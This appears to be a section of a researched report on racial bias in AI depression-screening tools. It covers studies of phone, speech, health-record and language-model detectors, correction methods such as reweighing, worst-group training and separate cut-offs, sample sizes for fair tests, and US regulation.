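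For *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) collected such data between 2019 and 2021 from 650 Americans, of whom 534 were White and 61 were Black. Each person contributed data for six two-week periods. The researchers trained a detector to predict whether the person scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8 at the end of each period, which 46% did on average.

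The detector was barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.57). Among Black participants it was no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50 (0.46 to 0.54). These intervals understate the uncertainty because they measure only how much the result changed when the researchers divided the same people into different training and test groups. They don't include how much it might change with a different group of 61 Black participants.

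The detector also did badly at ranking people of different races by risk. When the researchers paired a Black participant who was not depressed with a depressed participant of another race, the detector gave the depressed person the higher risk 48% of the time (45% to 50%). When they paired a depressed White participant with someone of another race who was not depressed, it did so 49% of the time (46% to 52%).

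The detector tended to overestimate risk for Black participants and underestimate it for White participants. A single cut-off for everyone would therefore produce more false alarms among Black people and more missed cases among White people, the opposite of the usual concern. It also overestimated risk for people who were older, female, unemployed, disabled or on low incomes, and underestimated it for those who were younger, male, employed, insured or on high incomes.

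Much of the racial difference may reflect these other characteristics. After the researchers adjusted for them, predicted risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.01 higher for Black participants without depression than for White participants without it. Among participants with depression, predicted risk was almost the same for Black and White people.

Adler and colleagues traced some of the errors to behaviour linked to higher odds of depression in some groups and lower odds in others. The table converts their results into the change in the odds of depression for a one-standard-deviation increase in each activity.

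| Behaviour | Lower odds of depression | Higher odds of depression |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around on a regular daily schedule | Employed people: 15% lower | People on disability: 55% higher |
| Spreading time across more places | Family income of $60,000 to $99,999: 29% lower | Family income under $20,000: 42% higher |
| Spending more time in transit | Insured people: 14% lower | Uninsured people: 38% higher |
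| Using the phone in the morning | Ages 18 to 25: 54% lower | Ages 65 to 74: 82% higher |

The detector learned from the larger groups to treat movement as a sign of good mental health. For someone with little money, moving around a lot could mean travelling to a risky job during the pandemic or going from office to office to claim benefits. These explanations are untested, and some of the figures are very uncertain. For example, only 22 participants were aged 65 to 74, and the increase of 82% could be from 7% to about 200%.

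None of these examples compares Black and White participants. But income differences in how well detectors work could still contribute to a racial gap, because Black Americans are more likely to have low incomes. A detector could be less accurate for Black people even if the link between movement and depression were the same for Black and White people with the same income.

Phone data may also add little to a questionnaire. Adler and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.68 by training models on each participant's own data over time. But assuming that everyone would repeat their first PHQ-8 result gave an AUC above 0.80. On this evidence, asking patients the eight questions once would be more useful than tracking their phones.

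The study's findings may not apply to other phone-based detectors. It included only people with Android phones, and the researchers dropped 288 of the 938 participants, who had completed too few questionnaires. The pandemic also changed where people went and why. Within this sample, though, the detector was not generally less accurate for smaller groups, so recruiting more Black participants might not be enough to fix it.

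### Health records

Detectors that use health records can draw on a patient's past diagnoses, prescriptions and visits. These records are created when people get care, so they contain less about people who get less of it. Suppose that each time a depressed patient sees a doctor, there is a 30% chance that the doctor records a sign of depression. The chance that the record contains at least one sign is 83% after five visits, but only 51% after two. A detector would therefore miss more of the patients who rarely see a doctor, even if it were equally good at finding the signs in every record.

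Prescriptions could have a similar effect. In the 2007 primary care records, fewer of the diagnosed African Americans had an antidepressant prescription, so a detector that relied on prescriptions would tend to give them lower scores. Biased diagnoses can also distort the labels the detector is trained to predict, so the same gap in care could affect both its inputs and its labels.

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* tested models that predict a related outcome, attempted suicide. It is much rarer than depression, and most people with depression never attempt it, so results for one may not hold for the other. At their cut-offs, the models had similar specificity for Black and White patients. Sensitivity and positive predictive value differed more, and both were zero for Black patients in some of the tests.

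The sensitivity of zero is based on the only Black patient in the primary care test data who had attempted suicide, so the result could only be 0% or 100%. The test data for mental health care included 12 such patients, so finding or missing one changed sensitivity by 8 percentage points. The researchers note that their results agree with earlier work on suicide prediction, but their data are too limited to show how large the gap is.

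They also compared how often the models flagged patients of each race. In all but one set-up, the racial group flagged least often was flagged at less than 60% of the rate of the group flagged most often. The researchers treat a ratio below 80% as a sign of unfairness, but a low ratio could also reflect a real difference in the rate of suicide attempts. In the remaining set-up the ratio was 97%, but a model can flag groups at equal rates and still flag the wrong people.

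Researchers have also used health records to predict postpartum depression and have tried to correct racial bias in those models. Calibration is especially important in these models because incomplete records could lead them to underestimate Black patients' risk, much as the algorithm Obermeyer studied underestimated their health needs.

### Results by type of input

| Input and study | People tested | Black participants | Finding |
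|---|---|---|---|
| Speech: Mazur and colleagues | 4,456 | About 420 | No gap at the cut-offs; a modest one is possible |
| Speech: Norbury and colleagues | About 1,490 | Included among 404 people who were not White | Similar ranking and error rates; possible gap in calibration |
| Phones: Adler and colleagues | 650 | 61 | Ranking no better than chance among Black participants; their risk overestimated relative to others |
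| Health records: *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* | Primary care and mental health patients | 1 and 12 with a suicide attempt | Lower sensitivity at the cut-off, but too few cases to measure the gap |

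## Can more data or statistical correction close the gap?

More data and statistical correction can close some gaps, but each method addresses only certain causes. If a tool misses more depression in Black patients, developers can recruit more Black participants, give some participants more weight in training, train the tool to improve results for the group it serves worst, remove race from the inputs or set a separate cut-off. Some of these methods can also equalise results across groups by making the tool nearly useless for everyone.

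### Recruiting more Black participants

Recruiting more Black participants helps if their data contain signs of depression that the model has had too few examples to learn. It does little if the data lack those signs, which may be why even a model trained on Black Facebook users' posts predicted their depression scores so poorly.

In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2022) compared datasets of very different sizes. They predicted depression from facts about people's lives, such as income and medical history, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A tool that flags everyone has 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

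| People in the dataset | Number | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| American 18-year-olds, many at risk of maltreatment as children | 911 | 0.62 |
| French university students | 4,184 | 0.62 |
| American survey participants | 36,259 | 0.72 |
| British adults | 461,033 | 0.73 |

Sensitivity was significantly lower for Black than for White participants in the smallest dataset, while the large American survey showed no significant racial differences. More data may help explain the difference, but the larger datasets also recorded more facts about each person, and each dataset defined depression differently, so size may not be the main reason for the difference.

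A developer with few Black participants can first train a model on everyone, then use the Black participants' data only to estimate how they differ from the rest. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of models based on health records, describes this approach, called transfer learning, in research on eye disease. Transfer learning needs fewer participants than a separate model would, but it works best when the groups are mostly alike.

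Simulating Black patients with a language model is not a good substitute for recruiting real ones. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) analysed 28,800 simulated mental health responses from four models and found that they did not match the epidemiology of any real population. A detector trained on such patients would learn the associations between race and depression in the language model's output.

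### Reweighing and removing race

Reweighing changes how much each person counts in training, so that race and the depression label are no longer statistically linked. Each person's weight is

(share of all people with that label) ÷ (share of the person's racial group with that label).

In the invented health records described earlier, 8.6% of all patients, 10.5% of White patients and 6.75% of Black patients had a depression diagnosis. Reweighting would give each diagnosed Black patient a weight of about 1.28 and each diagnosed White patient a weight of about 0.82. The weighted rate would then be 8.6% in both groups, and the detector would be less likely to treat characteristics common among Black patients as evidence against depression.

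However, the true rate in that example was 15% in both groups. The 825 depressed Black patients without a diagnosis would still be labelled as not depressed, so reweighing would not help the detector identify them. If depression really were less common among the Black patients, reweighing would make their predicted risk too high.

Removing race from the inputs is simpler. It works if the model's use of recorded race is the problem, but other inputs, such as neighbourhood or insurance, can carry much of the same information. Dang and colleagues found that removing characteristics such as race or sex only partly closed the gaps between groups. Reweighing generally did better without reducing accuracy. The exception was the smallest dataset, where every method they tested for closing the gap between the sexes clearly reduced accuracy.

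Two studies of postpartum depression disagree about which method is better. In 2021, Park and colleagues at IBM studied nearly 600,000 women covered by Medicaid, according to HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare*. They used insurance claims to predict postpartum depression and the use of mental health services among Black and White women. AHRQ PSNet's *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models* reports that reweighing reduced bias more than removing race did.

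Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, preferred to remove race from their model, which they were preparing for use at a New York medical centre. Its predictions would prompt low-risk help such as education or a social work referral. The table shows their results for 8,007 deliveries in 2019, with a cut-off at a predicted risk of 30%.

| Model | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC | Sensitivity for non-White minus White patients |
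|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race as an input | 95% | 48% | 0.96 | −5.6 points |
| Race removed, model retrained | 94% | 70% | 0.97 | −4.5 points |
| Reweighed, using recorded rates | 66% | 75% | 0.96 | −5.6 points |
| Reweighed, assuming a rate of 1 in 7 | 71% | 71% | 0.96 | −3.0 points |

Reweighing made the models miss many more cases at this cut-off, but the AUC barely changed, so they still ranked patients about as well as before. A lower cut-off would probably have recovered much of the lost sensitivity, which makes the comparison weaker evidence against reweighing. The original gap in sensitivity was also small.

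The researchers also consulted a review panel from the health system. Its members worried that doctors would see race listed as a top reason for a prediction and not know how to interpret or act on it. This argument for removing race does not depend on which method gives the smallest gap.

Neither study can show how many depressed Black women the models missed. Liu and colleagues compared White patients with everyone else, and only 6.9% of the 2019 patients were Black. They also used recorded diagnoses and doctors' notes to decide who was depressed. By that measure, non-White patients had postpartum depression about half as often as White patients, but in data from a wider network of clinics the two rates were almost equal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their corrected model could perpetuate any underdiagnosis of non-White patients.

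Changing the label addresses this more directly. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, trained models on the health records of 19,430 patients to predict high scores on screening questionnaires. The models missed a smaller share of high-scoring patients from racial and ethnic minorities than of high-scoring White patients.

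Their AUCs were 0.60 to 0.64, far below those in the table. The two studies used different inputs and patients, but the AUCs may also differ because health records predict diagnoses much better than they predict reported symptoms. A high AUC against diagnoses may therefore overstate how well a model finds depression.

Reweighing for one characteristic can also widen the gap for another. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* reports that reweighing by neighbourhood deprivation increased racial bias. A developer who balanced a depression detector by race could similarly worsen its results for men, including Black men, without noticing.

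### Training for the worst-served group

Ordinary training reduces the average error, so a large group can benefit at a small group's expense. Worst-group training instead minimises

max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …),

where *L*₁ is the average error in the first group, *L*₂ in the second, and so on. At each step, the software tries to improve results for whichever group currently has the largest error, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains.

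The method needs enough people in every group. If a group is small, the model can memorise its members instead of learning signs that apply to new patients. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), a study of medical scans, also warns that training on a small dataset can concentrate on a single difficult group. The researchers added a penalty that keeps the groups' weights closer to equal.

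In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari tried worst-group training on transcripts of the interviews with Ellie, the virtual interviewer. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a language model already trained on writing about mental health, to predict whether participants were depressed according to the PHQ-8. Because the interviews were long, they split each transcript into overlapping sections, classified each one with the model, and used the majority classification.

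They compared three ways of training the model: ordinary training, worst-group training, and training with an added penalty for the largest difference in error between any two groups. The specificities below are calculated from the sensitivities and balanced accuracies they report.

| Training method | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | African American | 46% | 96% | 0.71 |
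| Ordinary | White | 71% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Worst-group | African American | 74% | 71% | 0.72 |
| Worst-group | White | 63% | 67% | 0.65 |
| Penalty for differences | African American | 98% | 15% | 0.57 |
| Penalty for differences | White | 98% | 16% | 0.57 |

With ordinary training, the model missed more than half of the depressed African American participants. Worst-group training raised its sensitivity for African American participants by 28 percentage points but lowered its specificity by 25, so balanced accuracy for this group hardly changed. The model flagged more African American participants without becoming much better at distinguishing those who were depressed from those who were not. Its balanced accuracy for White participants fell by 10 percentage points.

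The penalty for differences produced almost identical sensitivities, so it scores best on the researchers' main fairness measure, which compares only sensitivity. But the resulting model wrongly flagged about 85% of people without depression in both groups. Junias and colleagues recommend worst-group training as the better compromise. That seems right, but their data give little evidence that either method solves the problem.

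The result calls for caution mainly because only nine African American participants were depressed. Each of them accounts for 11 percentage points of sensitivity, so the rise from 46% to 74% amounts to detecting two or three more people. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 19% to 73% if the model found four of the nine, and from 45% to 94% if it found seven. The researchers repeated the training many times, but that does not make up for having so few people to test.

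### Instructions and examples for language models

Junias and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small, older language model from OpenAI. They gave it a transcript to classify along with labelled transcripts from one, three or five other participants, without retraining it. With one example, its balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants and 0.66 for White participants.

This gap is larger than the fine-tuned model's and in the opposite direction, even though both models processed the same interviews. The nine depressed African American participants may have described their symptoms in ways that GPT-4o-mini could easily detect. The result is a reason not to assume that every detector works less well for Black Americans, but it is weak evidence that language models in general work better for them.

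The researchers then tried two sets of instructions. The first listed signs of depression, including frequent use of "I", which was unrelated to depression among the Black Facebook users. The second added that the model should avoid stereotypes and treat people equally. Neither changed the African American participants' balanced accuracy when the model had one example. The difference in sensitivity between African American and White participants fell from 26 percentage points with one example and no instructions to 14 with five examples and both sets of instructions. But balanced accuracy also fell, to 0.74 for African American participants and 0.62 for White participants.

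Telling a model to be fair has also had mixed results in other research. In *FAIR_XAI*, Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) told two small models to ignore race and gender, using data from 44 wellbeing coaching sessions. In one model, the difference in sensitivity between White and other participants fell from 33 points to zero, but its verdicts became slightly worse than chance. In the other, the difference rose from 6 points to 47. These figures are very uncertain because the sessions involved only 11 people and the labels came from a questionnaire about mood, not depression.

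Chiang and colleagues also tried a training penalty on a larger set of interviews, to discourage models from relying on features linked to gender. The resulting models classified everyone as not depressed. This removed the difference in sensitivity between men and women, and the models were still right about 70% of the time because most participants were not depressed.

Researchers have recently made more progress on language models' general social biases. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five methods that psychologists use to reduce people's stereotypes. They taught the methods to models through examples, further training, or instructions to revise an answer. Their best results combined an average bias of 2% on standard tests with 90% accuracy on reasoning problems. But the bias tests measure stereotyped answers, and a detector that avoids stereotypes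 can still fail to recognise how a particular person expresses depression.

A method for reducing dialect bias may be more relevant. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that language models favour standard American English even when a user writes in African American English. The researchers reduced this preference by adjusting the models' internal activity as they ran, without retraining them. This could help a detector that misses depression because it misreads the dialect. Nobody appears to have tested the method on depression, and it would not help with symptoms that people leave out of their writing.

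### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with accurate labels and plenty of data, a tool usually cannot be fair by every measure if depression is more common in one group than in another. The table shows a hypothetical tool that sorts people into high risk and low risk. It is perfectly calibrated because, in each group, half of the high-risk people and 5% of the low-risk people are depressed.

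| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 400 people, 200 depressed | 200 people, 100 depressed |
| Low risk | 600 people, 30 depressed | 800 people, 40 depressed |
| Share of the group with depression | 23% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 200 ÷ 230 = 87% | 100 ÷ 140 = 71% |
| People without depression wrongly flagged | 200 ÷ 770 = 26% | 100 ÷ 860 = 12% |

A high-risk result means the same in both groups, but the tool misses 29% of the depressed people in Group B and 13% in Group A. This happens because a smaller share of Group B is at high risk, so a larger share of its cases are among people at low risk.

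Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these figures constrain one another. If *p* is the share of a group with depression, *v* the positive predictive value and *s* the sensitivity, then

share of people without depression wrongly flagged = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *s*.

If two groups have the same *v* and *s* but different *p*, the shares wrongly flagged must differ. Chouldechova studied a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its critics pointed to unequal error rates between Black and White defendants, while its defenders pointed to equal predictive value. Both claims were correct because the two groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed.

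Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a risk instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- The predicted risks are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have it also get the same average score in each group.

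A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in both groups. They also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the condition is almost equally common in both groups.

The conflict may be modest for Black and White Americans, whose current rates of depression are similar. The 2022 PHQ-8 survey found no difference in prevalence that would force a conflict. Past-year rates in the National Survey of American Life differed slightly. At those rates, a calibrated tool that sorted people into two groups with risks of 30% and 2% would have a sensitivity of about 71% for African Americans and 76% for White adults. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain a sensitivity gap of a few percentage points, but probably not a very large one.

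Developers still have to choose which measure matters most. A flag in depression screening leads to an assessment, whereas in criminal justice it can lead to punishment. Dang et al. and Liu et al. both put sensitivity first because they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm. That choice is reasonable when the assessment is careful and the clinic has enough staff to do it.

### Separate cut-offs by race

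The most direct way to equalise sensitivity is to lower the cut-off for the group whose cases the tool misses. Dang and colleagues developed a method that tries every cut-off for a disadvantaged group and keeps the one whose sensitivity is closest to that of the whole population. They found that it generally reduced gaps without lowering balanced accuracy, though it increased false alarms in the disadvantaged group.

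A separate cut-off works well if the tool gives depressed Black patients lower scores than equally depressed White patients but still ranks Black patients well. It also needs enough cases. With nine depressed people, as in the Ellie interviews, a cut-off that catches seven of them depends on one person's score. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that a good cut-off is hard to find in small groups.

Supporters can argue that a separate cut-off corrects a fault in the tool. In the health records example, the average predicted risk was lower for Black patients although depression was equally common in both groups. A single cut-off would therefore treat the groups differently, which separate cut-offs could correct. Kleinberg and colleagues argue more generally that if a score means different things in two groups, a decision-maker has a reason to interpret it differently for each.

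Critics object that such a rule treats race, a social category, as biological. Telling doctors to "lower the cut-off if the patient is Black" could encourage them to believe that Black people have a different kind of depression. The concern also applies to software. *Same child, different risk* (2026) cites research in which four commercial language models repeated debunked medical claims about racial differences. Giving such a model the patient's race could introduce false beliefs as well as useful information.

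A race-specific cut-off does not have to assume anything about biology, since it could reflect differences in how people write, what they disclose or how doctors treat them. But these things also vary among Black Americans. A recent Caribbean immigrant and an African American whose family has lived in Georgia for generations would get the same adjustment, even if the tool underestimated depression in only one of them. Clinics also do not always know a patient's race. It was unknown for 25.5% of the patients in the network data used by Liu and colleagues.

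The case for separate cut-offs is weaker when the tool is already calibrated. Suppose a clinic assesses White patients whose predicted risk is at least 30% and Black patients whose predicted risk is at least 20%. It would assess a Black patient with a 22% risk but not a White patient with a 28% risk. This might be justified if missed cases did more harm among Black patients, for instance because they had fewer other routes to a diagnosis. But then the clinic could base the lower cut-off on access to care instead of race.

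Lowering the cut-off for everyone avoids using race. In the earlier example of a detector that scores people from 0 to 100, moving the shared cut-off from 50 to 41 would raise sensitivity from 55% to 85% for Black people and from 85% to 97% for White people. The gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 12, but both groups would have more false alarms.

For questionnaires, researchers have not shown a clear need for separate cut-offs for Black Americans. The Edinburgh scale is a common ten-item questionnaire that screens for depression around pregnancy and birth. *Polybrominated Diphenyl Ether Serum Concentrations and Depressive Symptomatology*, a study of pregnant African American women in a city, found that the standard cut-off of 10 worked best for them too. It cites earlier work by Tandon and colleagues that recommended the same cut-off.

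Even the best available cut-off can miss many cases if the questions work badly. *Racism-related stress and mental health among black women* cites research suggesting that the Edinburgh scale may not work well for identifying Black women with depression or anxiety. The researchers therefore also used the PHQ-8, which earlier work had validated in Black mothers after childbirth. Changing the questionnaire may sometimes be better than changing its cut-off.

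### Choosing a remedy

Developers should check the labels first, because any correction that relies on them can reproduce their errors. If the labels are sound, comparing how the tool ranks and scores people in each group can narrow down the cause of the gap.

| What a comparison with clinical interviews shows | Likely cause | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Records or questionnaires miss more depression in Black patients | Biased labels | Collect better labels and retrain |
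| The tool ranks Black patients well but scores them too low | Poor calibration | Recalibrate the scores or change the cut-off |
| The tool ranks Black patients badly, but improves as more take part | Too little data | Recruit more Black participants |
| The tool ranks Black patients badly even with plenty of data from them | Uninformative inputs | Look for different signs or ask direct questions |

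Reweighing and worst-group training help most when the data include enough Black participants to learn from but the training favours a larger group. They cannot add information missing from the data.

By these criteria, a lower cut-off might help men screened with the Kintsugi voice tool. It would mostly add false alarms for the Black users in the Facebook study, because their predicted scores were only weakly related to their real ones.

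## What an adequate test requires, and who demands one

To choose the right remedy, developers need to compare a tool's results with clinical interviews of enough Black patients. None of the detector studies described so far reports this comparison separately for Black participants. The test is feasible, but it requires hundreds of depressed participants, and American law does not generally mandate it.

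### Choosing the participants

A developer should first state who will use the tool and what will happen to the people it flags. If a clinic will use it to find unrecognised depression, the test should exclude patients already diagnosed with or treated for depression. Patients already in treatment may be easier to detect because they are more severely ill or more used to describing their symptoms. If a tool catches 90% of them but only 60% of other depressed people, a test with equal numbers of each will show a sensitivity of 75%, even though the tool will find only 60% of the people it is meant for.

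In a clinic, the best way to recruit is to choose people at random from the full list of Black adult patients. Researchers should invite them by phone, by letter and at appointments, pay them, and offer evening interviews that do not require a smartphone. An invitation forwarded by email would probably bring in mostly graduates, as it did in the surveys of Black women. Researchers should then compare participants with everyone on the list, by age, sex and insurance, to see who is missing. They should recruit White participants from the same clinics in the same way, or a difference between clinics could be mistaken for a difference between races.

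A patient list leaves out people who rarely see a doctor. The developer of a consumer app could reach them by drawing home addresses at random and asking the residents to use the app, though this costs more.

Counting the Black people in the training data is no substitute for this test. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) showed why in *Predictive Representativity*, a study of software that detects skin cancer. They trained five models on a standard image collection in which about 5% of the images show darker skin, roughly the proportion in the population the images came from. When they tested the models on 167 images from Bogotá, all five detected a smaller share of the cancers in darker skin than in lighter skin. The test was small and used images from another country, so skin tone may not be the only reason for the gap. But it shows that a sample can match its population and still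 produce a tool that works badly for a minority.

### The interview and the cut-off

A trained clinician should give every participant a structured interview within a few days of the screening, because depression can lift or return within weeks. The clinician must not know the tool's result, since it could influence the diagnosis. The interview should record symptoms separately from impairment and past care, because requiring either one for a diagnosis can create a racial difference that does not appear in symptoms alone.

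Clinicians usually know a patient's race, so hiding the tool's result from them does not remove any racial bias they have. A second clinician could rate a transcript of the interview with names and mentions of race removed. If the two disagreed more often about Black patients than about White patients, the interviews would be a less reliable standard for Black patients. This check is imperfect because a patient's wording can also suggest their race.

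The developer should fix the cut-off before seeing any results. With nine depressed participants, someone who knew their scores could set the cut-off just below the seventh highest and report a sensitivity of 78%, however poor the tool was. The developer should also decide in advance how to count people who get no result. The Kintsugi voice tool had a sensitivity of 72.4% among Black participants, but about 22% of them got no result. If the same share of depressed Black participants got no result, the tool flagged only about 56% of all those who were depressed.

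Researchers should report sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and calibration for Black participants. To check calibration, they group people with similar predicted risks and count how many in each group are depressed. If 200 Black participants had predicted risks of about 10% and the interviews found depression in 30 of them, the true rate would be 15%, and the tool would have understated their risk by a third.

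### How many people a test needs

Nine depressed participants, the number in the Ellie interviews, are far too few to estimate a tool's sensitivity precisely. If the tool detects seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 45% to 94%.

To estimate a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, researchers need about

1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *m*²

depressed participants. The 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, the answer is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246. Only some of the people interviewed will be depressed, so the last column of the table divides the number of cases by 15%, the assumed rate of depression.

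| Depressed Black participants | Margin around a sensitivity of 80% | Black people to interview |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points | 167 |
| 100 | 8 points | 667 |
| 246 | 5 points | 1,640 |
| 1,537 | 2 points | 10,247 |

If only 8% of the people interviewed were depressed, researchers would need 3,075 interviews to find 246 cases. Specificity is much easier to measure because most participants are not depressed. With 1,640 interviews, the margin of error around a specificity of 85% would be about 2 percentage points.

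Comparing Black and White patients takes more people, because chance affects both figures. If the true sensitivities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an average of *p*, each group needs about

[1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

depressed participants. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five.

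| True sensitivities | Depressed participants per group | People to interview per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 82 | 547 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 | 1,960 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 | 7,294 |

A smaller study that finds no significant difference does not show that the tool works equally well in both groups. To show that, the developer should set the largest acceptable gap in advance and test whether the data rule out a larger one. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, ruling out a shortfall of more than 10 percentage points among Black patients takes about 198 depressed people per group, with 80% power and a 5% risk of wrongly passing the tool. Ruling out a shortfall of more than 5 points takes about 792. Kintsugi's published results would meet the 10-point standard, but only if depression is defined by PHQ-9 scores.

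Researchers can reduce the number of interviews by giving everyone the PHQ-9 first, then interviewing everyone who scores 10 or more and a random quarter of the rest. Each person from that quarter would count four times. If the PHQ-9 had the 88% sensitivity and specificity of its original validation, a study of 1,640 people would need about 700 interviews, and the margin of error would widen from 5 points to roughly 6. However, about 7 interviewees would represent the 30 depressed people whom the PHQ-9 missed. If it missed more depressed Black patients than that, the estimate would be much less precise.

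### Differences among Black Americans

A screening tool can perform well for Black Americans on average but poorly for some of them. Researchers should at least report results by sex, since Kintsugi's tool missed more depressed men than women. Results by age also matter, because symptom scores were a weaker guide to depression in younger Black women in Nashville. Results by education would show whether a tool tuned mostly on graduates works for everyone else, and results by ancestry would separate African Americans from Caribbean Blacks and recent African immigrants.

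Dividing the sample into smaller groups makes the estimates less precise. If 30% of the 246 depressed participants were men, the margin of error for the test's sensitivity among men would be about 9 percentage points. If 10% were Caribbean, the margin for that group would be about 16 points. Researchers who want a firm answer about Black men have to recruit about 172 more depressed men.

Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 34% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Researchers should therefore choose one or two comparisons in advance, recruit enough people for those, and treat the others as leads for later studies.

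### Transcripts that contain the diagnostic questions

Even a large test can overstate the accuracy of software that detects depression from interview transcripts. When a clinician asks whether someone has lost interest in things and the person says yes, the software only has to copy the answer. The clinician bases the score on the same answer, so the software will agree with the clinician even if it could not detect depression in ordinary speech.

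In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They recruited 110 people at a university and interviewed each one twice. The first interview covered the person's life, including work, relationships, sleep and health. The second consisted of ten yes-or-no questions based on the official criteria for depression. Three language models read the transcripts and estimated which of the ten items applied. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo.

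| | Transcript of diagnostic questions | Transcript of life-history interview |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the diagnostic interview's score | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Share of the items present that the model found | 88% | 40% |
| Correlation with the PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The model seemed far better when it was given the diagnostic questions, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared its estimates with the PHQ-9, which participants had filled in separately. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the diagnostic interview itself correlated at only 0.58 with the PHQ-9, and a model that copied the interview perfectly could have done no better. More surprisingly, the model did just as well with the life-history transcripts.

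Li and colleagues conclude that a test on diagnostic transcripts measures whether a second rater would score the same answers the same way, not whether the software can detect depression elsewhere. They do not report results by race, but such a test could easily hide a racial gap. Black and White patients might answer direct questions equally clearly even if their ordinary conversation revealed depression to different degrees, as Facebook posts did.

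A fair test uses the kind of language that the detector will process in practice, collected before the diagnostic interview begins. Deleting the interviewer's questions is not enough, because a reply such as "yes, nearly every day" still reveals that the person reported a symptom. Follow-up questions can also reveal this if the interviewer asks them only of people who report one.

### Reporting standards

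Researchers and journals have agreed on much of what a study should report. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, calls for accuracy figures with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a similar checklist for studies that compare an AI system with a reference standard. Under the 2024 STANDING Together recommendations, developers should document who is in a dataset and who is missing, and identify groups for whom a tool might work less well.

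These standards are voluntary unless a journal or funder requires them, and they concern reporting more than design. A researcher could follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still report a sensitivity based on nine depressed African Americans. None of the three standards sets a minimum number of Black participants or a maximum acceptable gap between groups.

Even very uncertain figures for accuracy by race would improve on current practice, since neither of the 2026 studies of chatbot conversations gives any. Publishing them would show readers how little anyone knows.

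### The FDA and wellness products

The FDA has the clearest power to demand a test before release, but this depends on what a company says its product is for. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. A voice tool sold to detect depression would normally qualify. The agency generally does not regulate low-risk products for general wellness, such as apps that help people manage stress. A company might therefore avoid review by selling similar software for tracking mood or stress, without mentioning depression.

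In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for the AI devices it does review, recommending that developers report performance by subgroup, including race. Such guidance does not bind developers, but a reviewer can still ask for the figures. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA had not authorised any such device by then.

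The FDA has since begun to consider how to regulate generative AI in medicine more widely. In August 2026 it published a non-binding discussion paper to collect opinions on the technology's "unique risks" and possible benefits for patients (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

The paper proposes to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). By that approach, a chatbot that tells someone at home that they do not seem depressed would carry more risk than a tool that prompts a doctor to ask more questions, because the doctor can correct a mistake that the person at home may never learn of. If the FDA adopts the approach, it would have a reason to demand stronger evidence of the chatbot's sensitivity.

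### Federal transparency rules

A second federal requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the programme that certifies electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. They include the tool's intended use, its use of demographic data, and descriptions of its training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers have also had to disclose whether they assessed the tool for fairness and bias, HealthLeaders reports.

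A hospital could use this information to find out whether anyone had tested a depression detector on Black patients. But the requirement covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), so it did not apply to a chatbot or voice app that a company sold on its own. It also set no minimum accuracy for any racial group.

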